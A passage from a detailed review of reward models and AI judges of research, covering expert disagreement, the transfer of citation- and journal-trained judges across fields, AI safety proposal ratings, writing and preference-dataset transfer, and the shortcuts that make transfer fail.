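| PhD student 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD student 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
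| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

A model trained on a student's own ratings predicted that student's ratings better than a model trained on the other student's, but only by 1.9 points for the first student and 5.3 for the second. Most of what the models learned from one student applied to the other. For these two students, replacing human ratings with AI ratings made a bigger difference than switching between students, lowering performance by 9 to 34 points.

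The set-up may explain part of that difference. The models trained on AI ratings also had a literature review as input, while those trained on human ratings had only the request and the idea. The AI raters gave each idea seven separate scores, while the students gave one overall rating.

Gu and colleagues give no margins of error for the students, but the margins were about three points either way for two comparisons between models trained on AI ratings. If the students' margins were similar, the 5.3-point advantage would probably be real and the 1.9-point advantage could be due to chance. The researchers also used the same 80 requests to choose which version of each model to keep, which may inflate the scores of the models tested on their own student.

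Idea generators were then trained on these reward models. One student preferred their own generator's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30, results that could be due to chance. Neither student was asked to compare ideas from their own generator with ideas from the other student's. The AI raters were, and they chose the generator trained for them in 128 of 180 comparisons.

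Samples this small can show that two researchers have opposing tastes and that a model can learn some of the difference, but not how much researchers in general differ or how much a typical researcher would gain from a personal model. Fan and colleagues say they did not intend their seven researchers to represent the profession. If exactly one of the two models being compared is right on a fifth of pairs, a study would need about 600 test pairs, or 60 researchers judging ten pairs each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain.

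Studies of general chatbots already work on this scale. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses data from 1,287 people in the PRISM collection, with about six conversations each, and from a second group of 40 people, with about 3,750 labelled pairs each. It holds back half of the people to test how well a model adapts to someone new, and this design would also work well for experts.

### Whose judgement should count?

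Even perfect models of individual experts would not settle what to do when the experts disagree. If a model correctly predicts that Psychiatrist A would approve a reply and Psychiatrist C would reject it, the chatbot still has to either send or withhold the reply.

Modelling each expert separately is easiest to justify when the judgement mainly affects the person making it. A researcher looking for a project, for example, can reasonably want ideas that suit their own taste. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that the user should ideally be the one to judge a personalised reply. Its reward models, trained on pooled ratings, reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. But it didn't test personal models, so the low correlation may reflect noisy ratings or the models' small size as well as the pooling.

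A patient's safety, by contrast, shouldn't depend on which psychiatrist a developer happened to hire. *Jury Learning*, by Gordon and colleagues, argues that developers should choose the panel openly. Ordinary training also relies on a panel, because the majority of whoever labelled the data decides the outcome. When the researchers asked moderators of online communities to design panels for judging toxic comments, the 16 panels analysed had 2.9 times the share of non-white members in the original data. Using these panels changed 14% of the model's decisions.

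The program can also find the smallest change to a panel that would reverse a decision. This can show when a result depends on one or two seats, but it could help a developer find a panel that gives the answer they want. Choosing the panel openly makes the choice easier to challenge, but someone still has to decide whose values count. The panel members are simulations, so real experts might vote differently.

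A developer could also report how expert opinion divides instead of giving a single verdict. The report should then give the share of experts who would approve a reply, because the share of panels with a majority in favour can make a disputed question look settled. If 60% of experts would approve a reply, a majority would approve it in 75% of random panels of 11 and in about 98% of panels of 101. A funding committee could use the 60% figure when comparing proposals, but a chatbot would still need a rule for acting on it.

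Disputed items can also go to a human reviewer. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which people reviewed more of the contentious cases themselves when they saw arguments for the competing answers. Borgohain and Mariathas had little success predicting which cases would divide physicians, but they did not try predicting each physician's verdict separately, which might work better. A small panel with a published rule for settling ties would be easier to defend than a single reviewer who decides every case on which experts differ.

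## Do models trained to judge research in one field work in others?

Most of the reward models described so far judged the kind of work they were trained on. A small or new field may have too few experts and too short a record to train its own model, so its researchers might want to use one trained on a larger field. That works only if the model transfers, meaning it also judges well in a domain absent from its training data. The largest test of transfer in judging research used citations.

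### Scientific Judge

Tong and colleagues trained language models, which they called Scientific Judge, to predict which of two papers has more citations. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million arXiv papers, matching the papers in each pair by subcategory and approximate date. The more cited paper had to lead by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. Of the pairs, 83% were in physics, 10% in computer science, 4% in mathematics and 2% in other subjects.

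A judge reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and names one of the papers. It was trained with reinforcement learning, as described earlier.

The main test has 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data. The winner in each pair has at least 32 more citations than the loser and at least twice as many, so these are clearer cases than many of the training pairs. To test transfer, Tong and colleagues trained a second version of each judge on computer science pairs alone. The results for two of their largest models were:

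| Field of the test pairs | Qwen3-30B, untrained | Trained on computer science | Trained on all fields | Qwen2.5-32B, untrained | Trained on computer science | Trained on all fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 73.4% | 82.7% | 83.5% | 62.5% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Mathematics | 79.9% | 83.3% | 89.7% | 73.5% | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| Physics | 64.4% | 70.9% | 81.2% | 60.3% | 79.1% | 79.4% |
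| Other subjects | 63.9% | 71.2% | 77.4% | 60.1% | 78.9% | 78.4% |
| All pairs | 69.7% | 76.4% | 82.7% | 63.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% |

Training on computer science made Qwen3-30B more accurate in every field, so some of what it learned transferred. But the gain was much smaller outside computer science. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points in physics and 3.4 in mathematics, compared with 16.8 and 9.8 when the model was trained on all fields.

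The two versions were also trained on different amounts of data, because the computer science set contains only 75,530 pairs. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs, so a model with a tenth of the data should do worse even if the field made no difference. But the field seems to have mattered for Qwen3-30B, because the extra 645,000 pairs from other fields raised its accuracy by less than one point in computer science and by ten points in physics. Training another model on 75,530 pairs drawn from all fields would be a firmer test.

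For Qwen2.5-32B, the gap between training only on computer science and training on all fields almost disappears. The version trained only on computer science was as accurate in physics as the version that also had almost 600,000 physics pairs. Qwen2.5-14B was 79.6% accurate overall after training only on computer science and 79.9% after training on all fields. The gap is between four and seven points for the smaller Qwen2.5 models and more than eight for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-30B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it may behave more like the small models than like other models of its size. Larger models may therefore transfer better, but there is another possible explanation.

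### Better judgement or steadier answers?

Because these tests count a verdict only if it is right in both orders, a judge can improve its score by learning more about which papers attract citations, or just by giving the same answer whichever paper comes first. Its ordinary accuracy, averaged over the two orders, is:

ordinary accuracy = strict score + ½ × (share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order)

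A verdict that changes when the order of the pair is swapped is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it counts as half correct in ordinary accuracy. All such pairs fail the strict test. If the strict score is s, ordinary accuracy must therefore lie between s and (1 + s)/2.

For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the strict score rose by almost 57 points, from 5.3% to 61.9%. Its ordinary accuracy was at most 52.7% before training, so it rose by at least nine points. More consistent answers could account for most of the remaining rise in the strict score.

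For Qwen2.5-32B, these limits are consistent with no improvement in judgement. The untrained model's strict score of 63.5% is compatible with an ordinary accuracy of up to 81.8%, which equals its strict score after computer science training. But the untrained model would reach that accuracy only if it never picked the wrong paper in both orders, which is unlikely. If the order caused half of the failures in each version, ordinary accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.4%, a gain of about 14 points, compared with 18 for the strict score.

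A model that learns to give the same verdict whichever order a pair is shown in should do so in any field, because this steadiness doesn't depend on the subject. This may be why training on computer science pairs was enough for Qwen2.5-32B, which started with a low score. Qwen3-30B started higher and had less to gain from steadier answers, so its ten-point gap in physics is better evidence that some of the skill is specific to a field. Tong and colleagues could settle the matter by publishing how often each model's verdict changed with the order.

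General-purpose models also do well without training on citations. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% overall, one point below the best Scientific Judge. It scored higher than every trained judge in computer science, at 87.5%, but was behind the best judge by about four points in physics and five in mathematics. Some of its accuracy may come from training data that discussed the papers, since the main test uses papers published before the model's release.

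### New papers, other measures and biology

Tong and colleagues also tested the judges trained on all fields against papers and measures that were not in the training data. These are the results for Qwen3-30B, under the same strict rule:

| Test | Pairs | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
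| Altmetric scores for online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations of biology papers on bioRxiv | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The 2025 papers appeared after the period covered by the training pairs, but a model's earlier training data might still have included information about some of them. Tong and colleagues therefore separately analysed 194 pairs published after the Qwen3 models were released. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 69.6% to 81.4%, and earlier exposure to the papers can't explain that increase.

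The older Qwen2.5-32B did less well on new papers, scoring 81.5% on the main test and 73.9% on papers from 2025. Its untrained version also lost four points, so the new pairs may have been harder for it in general. A model released in 2024 was trained on little text about the topics that were popular in 2025, which could make it worse at predicting which papers other researchers will use.

The choice of pairs is probably the main reason the ICLR result is higher than the 51.6% that a judge from the same project scored on the review pairs of Xin and colleagues. The papers in Xin and colleagues' pairs could differ by as little as half a point. Tong and colleagues kept only the top and bottom tenth of submissions each year, after removing papers whose reviewers were unsure or disagreed widely, and the median difference within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The judge could apparently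 tell the best-reviewed papers from the worst, which is much easier than choosing between two papers near the borderline. It also read abstracts in this test, which often report results, while Xin and colleagues showed it only the ideas.

Altmetric scores combine mentions on social media and in news stories, policy documents and patents. A famous paper is likely to have both a high attention score and many citations, so this test is only partly independent of citation counts.

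Tong and colleagues ran two further tests to check whether the judges relied on simple clues. The first used 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and matched by subcategory and quarter of publication. The second used 245 pairs with closely similar titles and abstracts. Training raised the scores of both Qwen3 models by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these tests. A famous author or a popular broad topic can't fully explain those gains, although more consistent answers could explain some of them.

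Biology is the most demanding test, because bioRxiv is a separate website and none of its papers were in the training data. The more-cited paper in each pair had at least four times as many citations as the other, a wider ratio than in the main test, but the best judge was still 12 points less accurate on the biology pairs. Training raised its accuracy on them by 5.6 points, or nine more correct pairs out of 160, and Qwen3-4B got five more right. The other six judges gained between 10 and 42.5 points, but they all scored below 51% before training, so much of their improvement may come from steadier answers.

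### Training an idea generator on the judge

Tong and colleagues used a judge of this kind to train a second set of models, called Scientific Thinker, to propose research. Training used 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025. For each paper, the model read the title and abstract and wrote eight follow-up ideas. A small Scientific Judge, based on Qwen3-4B, compared every idea with each of the other seven, and the idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

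Three general-purpose models then compared the ideas from before and after training, by majority vote. The trained 30-billion-parameter model's idea won for 81.5% of the test papers from the same months and 83.0% of papers from later in the year.

Most of that improvement came without training the judge on citations. When Tong and colleagues used Qwen3-4B without this training as the judge, the resulting generator still won 73.0% of comparisons on papers from the same months and 70.5% on the later ones. Citation training added 8.5 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively.

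The graders were also AI models, given the same instructions as the reward model to say which idea would get more citations as a paper. The result shows that the generator learned to write ideas that score well with other language models as well as with the one that trained it. Tong and colleagues checked the graders on pairs of published papers, where their majority was right 84.4% of the time. But the generated ideas have no citation counts to check against, because nobody has carried them out. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest carrying out some of the ideas in future work.

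### From management to other social sciences

Gong and colleagues argue that records of journal decisions are a better guide than citations to what evaluators value, because journals decide before publication and citations accumulate afterwards. Their models placed management pitches in four journal tiers more accurately than editors did. This work was part of a larger study of eight social sciences.

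For each of the other seven fields, new models were trained on that field's own journals and tested on 200 pitches. The most accurate model in each field scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology). Guessing would score 25%. Two leading general-purpose models averaged 34.3% and 30.9% across the eight fields. The training sets were small, ranging from 2,094 to 5,593 pitches per field.

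These results show that the same method works in many fields when it is given examples from each one, but not that a model trained in one field works in another. A psychology department could train its own judge this way, but a department in a field without a settled ranking of journals could not.

Gong and colleagues tested transfer by running all four management models on the other seven fields without further training. They call this test exploratory and base their main claim on the models trained separately in each field. They report that larger models were more robust when the field changed, even though all four were about equally accurate on management.

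In a related test, Gong and colleagues shortened the management pitches to brief statements of the idea. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, while that of the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, apparently because the smaller model had come to rely on details that the short versions left out. A developer who compared the two on full pitches would have chosen the model that was less accurate on short ones.

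The age of the training papers had a smaller effect. A model trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer papers. The model trained on older papers had fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. It also classified about 50% too many pitches as exceptional, and Gong and colleagues think journals had become more selective since 2020.

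The same problem could affect any transfer between fields. The meaning of "exceptional" in sociology depends on which journals the researchers put in the top tier. A model trained on management pitches might rank sociology pitches correctly but put the boundaries between tiers in the wrong places. Asking it to choose the better of two sociology pitches would test its ranking separately, as the pairwise test did within management.

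### Asking researchers directly

Citations and journal tiers both reflect past decisions about finished papers. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) instead asked researchers to judge proposals that nobody had carried out. Their project, *TASTE* (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), covers research on preventing harm from AI systems and is unrelated to the graphic-design dataset of the same name.

The judges were ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions, such as how to find out why a defence that passes its tests fails in real use. Four researchers judged all three proposals for each question, which gave 540 assessments. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or about six minutes each.

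The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement with the two researchers in the other pair, who hadn't taken part in the discussion:

| Confidence of the researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

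Agreement between the first judgements was barely above chance, with a kappa of about 0.06. Baig and colleagues highlight a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, but the higher figure counts only judgements made with strong confidence after discussion. Across all judgements, agreement fell slightly after discussion. The 68% also comes from only 65 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 11 points.

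Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers had disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, which only an experiment can show. In 21% they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal, which discussion can quickly fix, and in 9% one of them didn't know of relevant earlier work.

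For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

*TASTE* estimates how well another expert would match the labels by taking a score for each proposal from researchers outside the original pair, sometimes a different researcher for each proposal. The higher score matched the label 77% of the time. A shorter account of *TASTE* gives 83% for the 50 pairs of proposals where one outside researcher scored both. The paper's filter is fairer than one that deletes disputed items, because it uses only the scores of the person who supplied the label. But it still selects clear cases, so the 77% doesn't measure how often these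 researchers agree in general.

The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the labelled proposal 60% of the time. The others scored between about 41% and 60%, and nearly all were within the range expected from guessing. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. Fable 5 scored 48% when it did little reasoning and 60% when it did as much as possible.

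Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. If its overall score comes from the same set-up, it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs in which both proposals addressed the same question. The instructions said not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models' explanations suggest that they focused on this anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models gained 17 points on those 18 pairs.

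Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Baig and colleagues studied only one field, and they did not train a reward model, so their results don't show whether training would work better.

The experts in the study may themselves have had trouble with transfer, since they sometimes judged proposals from parts of AI safety outside their own speciality. Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies match proposals to narrower areas of expertise, partly because disagreements about the facts were so common. If specialists in one branch of a young field find it hard to judge work in another, their labels may not be a good test of whether a model can judge it.

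SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger set of judgements, covering 1,099 research proposals taken from real papers. Its labels come from the reviews of those papers, and experts also judged 327 of the proposals without seeing anything else. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) reports that the language models in the study were strongly biased towards approving proposals.

### Measured results in place of opinions

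*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to predict which of an AI research agent's machine-learning solutions are worth running. Such an agent, a program that writes and runs its own experiments, can propose far more solutions than it has time to test. Despite the paper's title, the labels are measured results rather than researchers' judgements.

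Foster and colleagues did not train these models on preferences, so the models are not reward models in the sense used here, but their task is similar. The model reads two proposed solutions, including their code, along with earlier attempts and their scores, and picks the more promising one. The correct choice is the solution that led to the higher test score, counting later improvements built on it. Disagreement between experts therefore does not limit accuracy. Results can still vary from run to run, so Foster and colleagues dropped pairs with nearly equal scores.

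On 1,000 pairs, three leading models were right between 64.7% and 67.4% of the time from reading alone. Combining their reasoning raised this to 69.4%. A version that could first run small experiments did much better:

| What the model could do before choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Read the proposals and earlier results | 64.7–67.4% |
| Run experiments for up to 5 minutes | 78.5% |
| Run experiments for up to 30 minutes | 82.8% |
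| Run experiments for up to 4 hours | 84.0% |

Five minutes of testing helped more than combining three models. Much of what determines whether a solution will work is evidently hard to see in its description. A reward model that only reads proposals would have the same problem in any field, no matter how many verdicts it was trained on.

Foster and colleagues also tested a modest kind of transfer. They chose the method's settings using tasks on images, video and audio, then evaluated it on 20 tasks involving text and tables, with a different language model. On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, the research agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 with reading alone and to 0.729 with small experiments. Running every candidate and keeping the best at each step would have scored 0.748. A run with either method beat an ordinary run only about 59% of the time, and the margin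 of error extended almost down to 50%. The researchers hadn't changed the models' weights, so they were transferring a way of asking the question.

Models can be good at finding out what works but poor at predicting experts' opinions. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models and 24 human experts design experiments for eight machine-learning problems, while another model wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same scores as the best human attempts in less than half the computing time. Its predecessor, Opus 5, was near chance at predicting which proposals AI safety researchers preferred. The tasks differ in many ways. One difference is that Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that give quick feedback, while a researcher comparing two untested proposals gets none.

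Kanke studied an intermediate case, in which six models read recent papers on language technology and proposed sets of five small experiments. The models ranked the experiments in each set before a separate program ran them all. In 38% of sets, the top-ranked experiment was the one AI auditors later valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But choosing the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well. Kanke also cites a study in which AI-generated ideas lost their apparent advantage over human ones once researchers carried out both. Even experts' opinions of a proposal can therefore be a poor guide to its results.

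### What counts as another field?

Physicists and computer scientists study different things but publish in similar ways. They post abstracts in English on the same website, claim to have improved on earlier work, and cite tools and methods that many others can use. A model that learns these habits from computer science papers should also predict citations in physics, even if it has learned little physics.

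In one published example that fits this account, a Scientific Judge had to choose between a paper on a training algorithm and one on generating training data. It correctly picked the algorithm paper, reasoning that such methods stay useful longer than ways of preparing data, which change quickly. Tong and colleagues attribute the correct choice to the model taking into account how general the topic was and how citations build up. Similar reasoning could help in almost any science.

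Some of the fields also overlap. The "other subjects" in the transfer test include statistical machine learning and image and audio processing, which are close to parts of computer science. Training on computer science gave Qwen3-30B just over half of the possible gain on those subjects, but less than 40% in physics and mathematics. The management papers in the social science study included organisational psychology, so psychology is not an entirely new field for a model trained on them. Gong and colleagues also turned every paper into a pitch with the same procedure and used the same four tiers in every field.

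These results are worth taking seriously even if they reflect a publication culture that the fields share. If scientists everywhere value work that others can build on, a model that has learned to recognise such work has learned something real about scientific judgement. A small field with the same habits could benefit from a model trained in another field. But shared biases transfer just as well. If researchers in every field cite fashionable topics too much, a model that scores those topics highly will look accurate in all of them, and testing it on yet another field's citations won't reveal the bias.

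A stricter test would change the kind of judgement along with the field. For example, researchers could train a judge on computer science citations and test whether it predicts which of two untested proposals a panel of microbiologists prefers. They could also run existing citation judges on the AI safety proposals or the machine-learning solutions described above, which would take little work. The evidence so far suggests these tests would be much harder to pass. The best citation judge was 12 points less accurate on biology papers than on the main test, and a judge trained on citations was close to chance at predicting ordinary review decisions even within machine learning. A funder who used such a judge to choose between microbiology proposals would be changing both the field and the kind of judgement.

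## Where else has transfer been tested, and what makes it fail?

Judge models trained on citations kept much of their accuracy when applied across sciences with similar publishing practices. Researchers have also tested reward models for prose, chatbot replies and translations on material unlike their training data. Some tests changed the topic or the kind of text, while others changed who judged it or the criteria they used. These differences help explain why transfer fails.

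### Judging prose or spotting AI text?

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their writing reward models on 1,000 pairs from LAMP, each an AI-written paragraph and a professional writer's revision of it. The most accurate model started from ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, and learned both to pick the revision and to predict the writer's scores for the two paragraphs.

They tested it on 4,729 pairs from five datasets, of which only LAMP resembled the training data. For comparison, they also tested an early general-purpose Skywork reward model; OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading chatbot; and Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

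| Test set | Pairs | Writing reward model | Pangram | Skywork | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror: AI text against human text | 1,120 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 90.3% | 7.5% |
| Art or Artifice: long stories by AI or people | 144 | 80.6% | 72.6% | 68.1% | 56.2% |
| LAMP: AI paragraphs, some with revisions | 1,206 | 72.6% | 56.5% | 54.2% | 37.8% |
| Style Mimic: two human writers | 300 | 67.3% | 47.3% | 34.0% | 47.7% |
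| LM Arena: AI text, with votes from the public | 1,959 | 51.0% | 48.4% | 55.8% | 55.4% |
| Average of the five sets | | 74.3% | 65.0% | 60.5% | 40.9% |

The average of 74.3% gives every test set equal weight. Giving every pair equal weight lowers it to 70.0%, because the model did no better than chance on the large set of public votes.

A program can also get some of these pairs right just by recognising which text a human wrote. Pangram detects AI-written text and does not judge quality, but it averaged 65.0% because the human text was the better one in Synthetic Mirror. Training on LAMP encourages this shortcut, because the human revision is the preferred text in every pair.

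Detecting AI text doesn't help on Style Mimic, because people wrote both passages in each pair. The writing model beat Pangram there by 20 percentage points, which is the best evidence that it learned something about prose that carries over to new texts. However, the 300 pairs come from only about 50 writing tasks, so the margin of error is probably wider than the usual five or six points.

Models without special training also reached that accuracy on Style Mimic. GPT-4o scored 67.3% with five examples in its prompt, and OpenAI's o1 scored 68.7% with none. A much larger reward model, based on Llama 3.1 70B and trained on the same LAMP pairs, scored 74.9% on LAMP, slightly more than the ModernBERT model, but only 43.0% on Style Mimic. Choosing between these two reward models by their LAMP accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the one that transferred worse.

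As with research ideas, a high score on a general benchmark poorly predicted performance on a specialist task. The Skywork model scored 93% on RewardBench but averaged 60.5% here, and 53.0% without the AI-against-human set. On Style Mimic it scored 34.0%, well below chance, which means it usually favoured the passage that experts liked less.

#### Nine writers

Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared the writing reward model's scores with the choices of nine professional writers. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. Versions of the two models that had learned to edit from LAMP then produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the researchers discarded any revision that the reward model scored below its draft. Three writers ranked each draft alongside its highest-scoring revision and a random one of the remaining revisions.

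The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. About three-quarters of the improvement over the draft therefore came from choosing the revision by score, and a quarter from revising.

The model's predictions were also more reliable when the gap between two texts' scores was larger. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. Across all pairs, the figure was 66%.

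The model's selections also came first in product marketing, which was absent from LAMP, so some of its judgement transferred to a new kind of writing. The change was modest, though, because every text was still an AI draft or a revision by an AI editor that had learned from the same corpus as the reward model.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then added the published human paragraphs described earlier to the training data, retrained the model and used it to score new texts. Passages by award-winning authors had a median score of 8.9, while those by chatbots from early 2025 had medians between 4.8 and 6.6. This comparison has the same weakness as Synthetic Mirror. The added paragraphs all had high training scores, so the model could have learned to give high scores to any human writing.

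### From one preference dataset to another

Two datasets can claim to measure the same quality and still reward different replies. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one dataset of chatbot replies and tested them on others. Three of the datasets cover helpfulness and three cover harmlessness. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on each dataset's original labels, were:

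| Training dataset | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | HelpSteer3 67.8%, UltraFeedback 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | Anthropic Helpful 61.0%, UltraFeedback 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 77.3% | Anthropic Helpful 64.7%, HelpSteer3 71.3% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | PKU-SafeRLHF 92.6%, RAIL 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 89.3% | Anthropic Harmless 64.9%, RAIL 81.2% |
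| RAIL | 91.1% | Anthropic Harmless 70.2%, PKU-SafeRLHF 96.5% |

Some datasets are harder than others, so a transferred model should be compared with one trained on data from the same dataset as the test. On Anthropic Helpful, for example, the model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 61.0% and the model trained on Anthropic Helpful scored 72.6%, so moving between datasets lowered the score by about 12 points.

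Across all six datasets and two families of models, the average drop from transfer was 5.2 points. The drop was much larger between helpfulness datasets (8.4 points) than between harmlessness datasets (2.0 points).

On PKU-SafeRLHF, models trained on other datasets even beat the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. The RAIL model scored 96.5% and the PKU-SafeRLHF model 89.3%, although RAIL is the smaller dataset. Le and colleagues do not explain this result. Harmlessness may be a more uniform standard than helpfulness. The preferred reply is also usually the shorter one in all three datasets. Choosing the shorter reply could not by itself produce an accuracy above 90%, but learning to do so would help a model to transfer.

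The helpfulness datasets differ in several ways at once. Preferred replies average 389 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Anthropic's annotators picked the better of two replies, HelpSteer3's annotators graded how much better one reply was than the other, and GPT-4 rated the replies in UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't separate the effects of topic, style and standard.

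#### Staying close to the pretrained model

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset damages general knowledge that a language model already has. Their remedy, called ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalises the reward model for moving away from it:

loss = preference loss + λ × (average squared change in the network's internal numbers)

The changes are those in the final layer as the network reads each reply, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The smallest of the three values tested, 0.0001, worked best because stronger penalties stopped the model from learning the preferences.

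One test of ANCHOR used models that learn from another model's labels. A small reward model learned from half of each dataset and labelled the other half, and a larger model then learned from those labels. With ordinary training, the larger models scored 6.4 points below a model trained on the test dataset's original labels, compared with 5.5 points below with ANCHOR.

ANCHOR therefore removed most of the extra loss caused by the small model's labels. The remaining shortfall was about as large as the 5.2 points seen when models learn from the original labels. The experiments don't show whether ANCHOR would help a model trained directly on experts' verdicts.

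The effect varied widely between pairs of datasets. Accuracy rose in 17 of the 24 tests on a dataset other than the one used for training. For Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, it rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. For Qwen models on the same two datasets, it fell from 59.4% to 56.8%, below the accuracy of the small model that had supplied the labels. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to did not solve the problem.

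### Translation in an unfamiliar field

Automatic translation metrics provide an older test of transfer, with professional judges. Most of the human ratings used to train COMET and similar metrics came from an annual translation competition that repeated the same kinds of text, such as news. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the metrics still work on biomedical abstracts, using about 25,000 ratings from linguists with medical experience across 11 translation directions.

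A metric's correlation with human ratings depends partly on how much the translations vary in quality, so a lower correlation on medical text would not prove that the metric had become worse. Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured each metric's lead over simple programs that count matching words or characters. Metrics trained on ratings had a much smaller lead on medical text than on the competition's usual texts, and a few had none. Metrics that used a language model without being trained on ratings did not show this drop.

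COMET was still the best metric on the medical abstracts, but it had lost much of its advantage over simpler metrics.

These results apply to the metrics available in 2024. The newer metrics that Proietti and colleagues compared with human annotators may work better on medical text, but their strong results on standard test sets can't show that, because COMET also did well on familiar text.

### Why transfer fails

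#### Shortcuts

A reward model can score well on familiar data by using a clue that has little to do with quality. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such clues by comparing how well models predict a preference pair when they have and have not trained on it:

memorisation = P(correct verdict after training on the pair) − P(correct verdict without it)

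Suppose a model gives the preferred reply a probability of 90% if the pair was in its training data and 40% if it wasn't. The memorisation score is the difference, 0.5, which suggests that the pair breaks the general rules the model has learned. A pair with probabilities of 90% and 88% follows those rules.

Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same small model on 25 overlapping samples from each of two large collections of chatbot preferences. They left each pair of responses out of five of the samples, then looked for features of the pairs that predicted the models' probabilities for them.

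In PRISM, 21 language models wrote the replies, and which model wrote a reply was one of the strongest predictors of whether annotators preferred it. The reward models never saw the language models' names but could recognise their styles. On new pairs, the reward models did well when the annotator had chosen a reply from a generally popular model, and much worse when the annotator had chosen one from an unpopular model, because they could learn those exceptions only by memorising them.

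In the second collection, an important predictor was whether the annotator had no education beyond secondary school. Nearly all of the annotators in this group had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or in the topics they discussed, so the models may have learned a side effect of how the researchers assembled the dataset.

Length and compliance had similar effects. The reward models predicted new pairs well when the annotator had chosen a longer, more complex reply or one that did what the user asked. They had to memorise cases in which the annotator preferred a short answer or a refusal. A model with these biases would be poor at judging medical advice, where the best reply may be a brief instruction to call an ambulance.

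These are associations, since the experiment did not alter the replies to see whether the scores changed. They match what happened to the writing models, which had a strong clue about who had written each text. Relying on such a clue causes problems only when it disappears, as it does when both writers are human, or points the other way.

#### Missing knowledge

A model may also lack the knowledge to judge an unfamiliar subject. Zouhar and colleagues tested this by training XLM-RoBERTa, a language model used by the metrics BERTScore and COMET, on more biomedical text. BERTScore became more accurate. It compares the language model's representations of words in a translation and a reference, without learning from human ratings. COMET did not improve, even though it starts from the same language model.

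A lack of medical knowledge was part of the problem for BERTScore, but COMET's scores depended on what it had learned from ratings of other kinds of text, and training it on medical text did not change that. A developer adapting a reward model to microbiology might likewise gain little from training it on microbiology papers alone.

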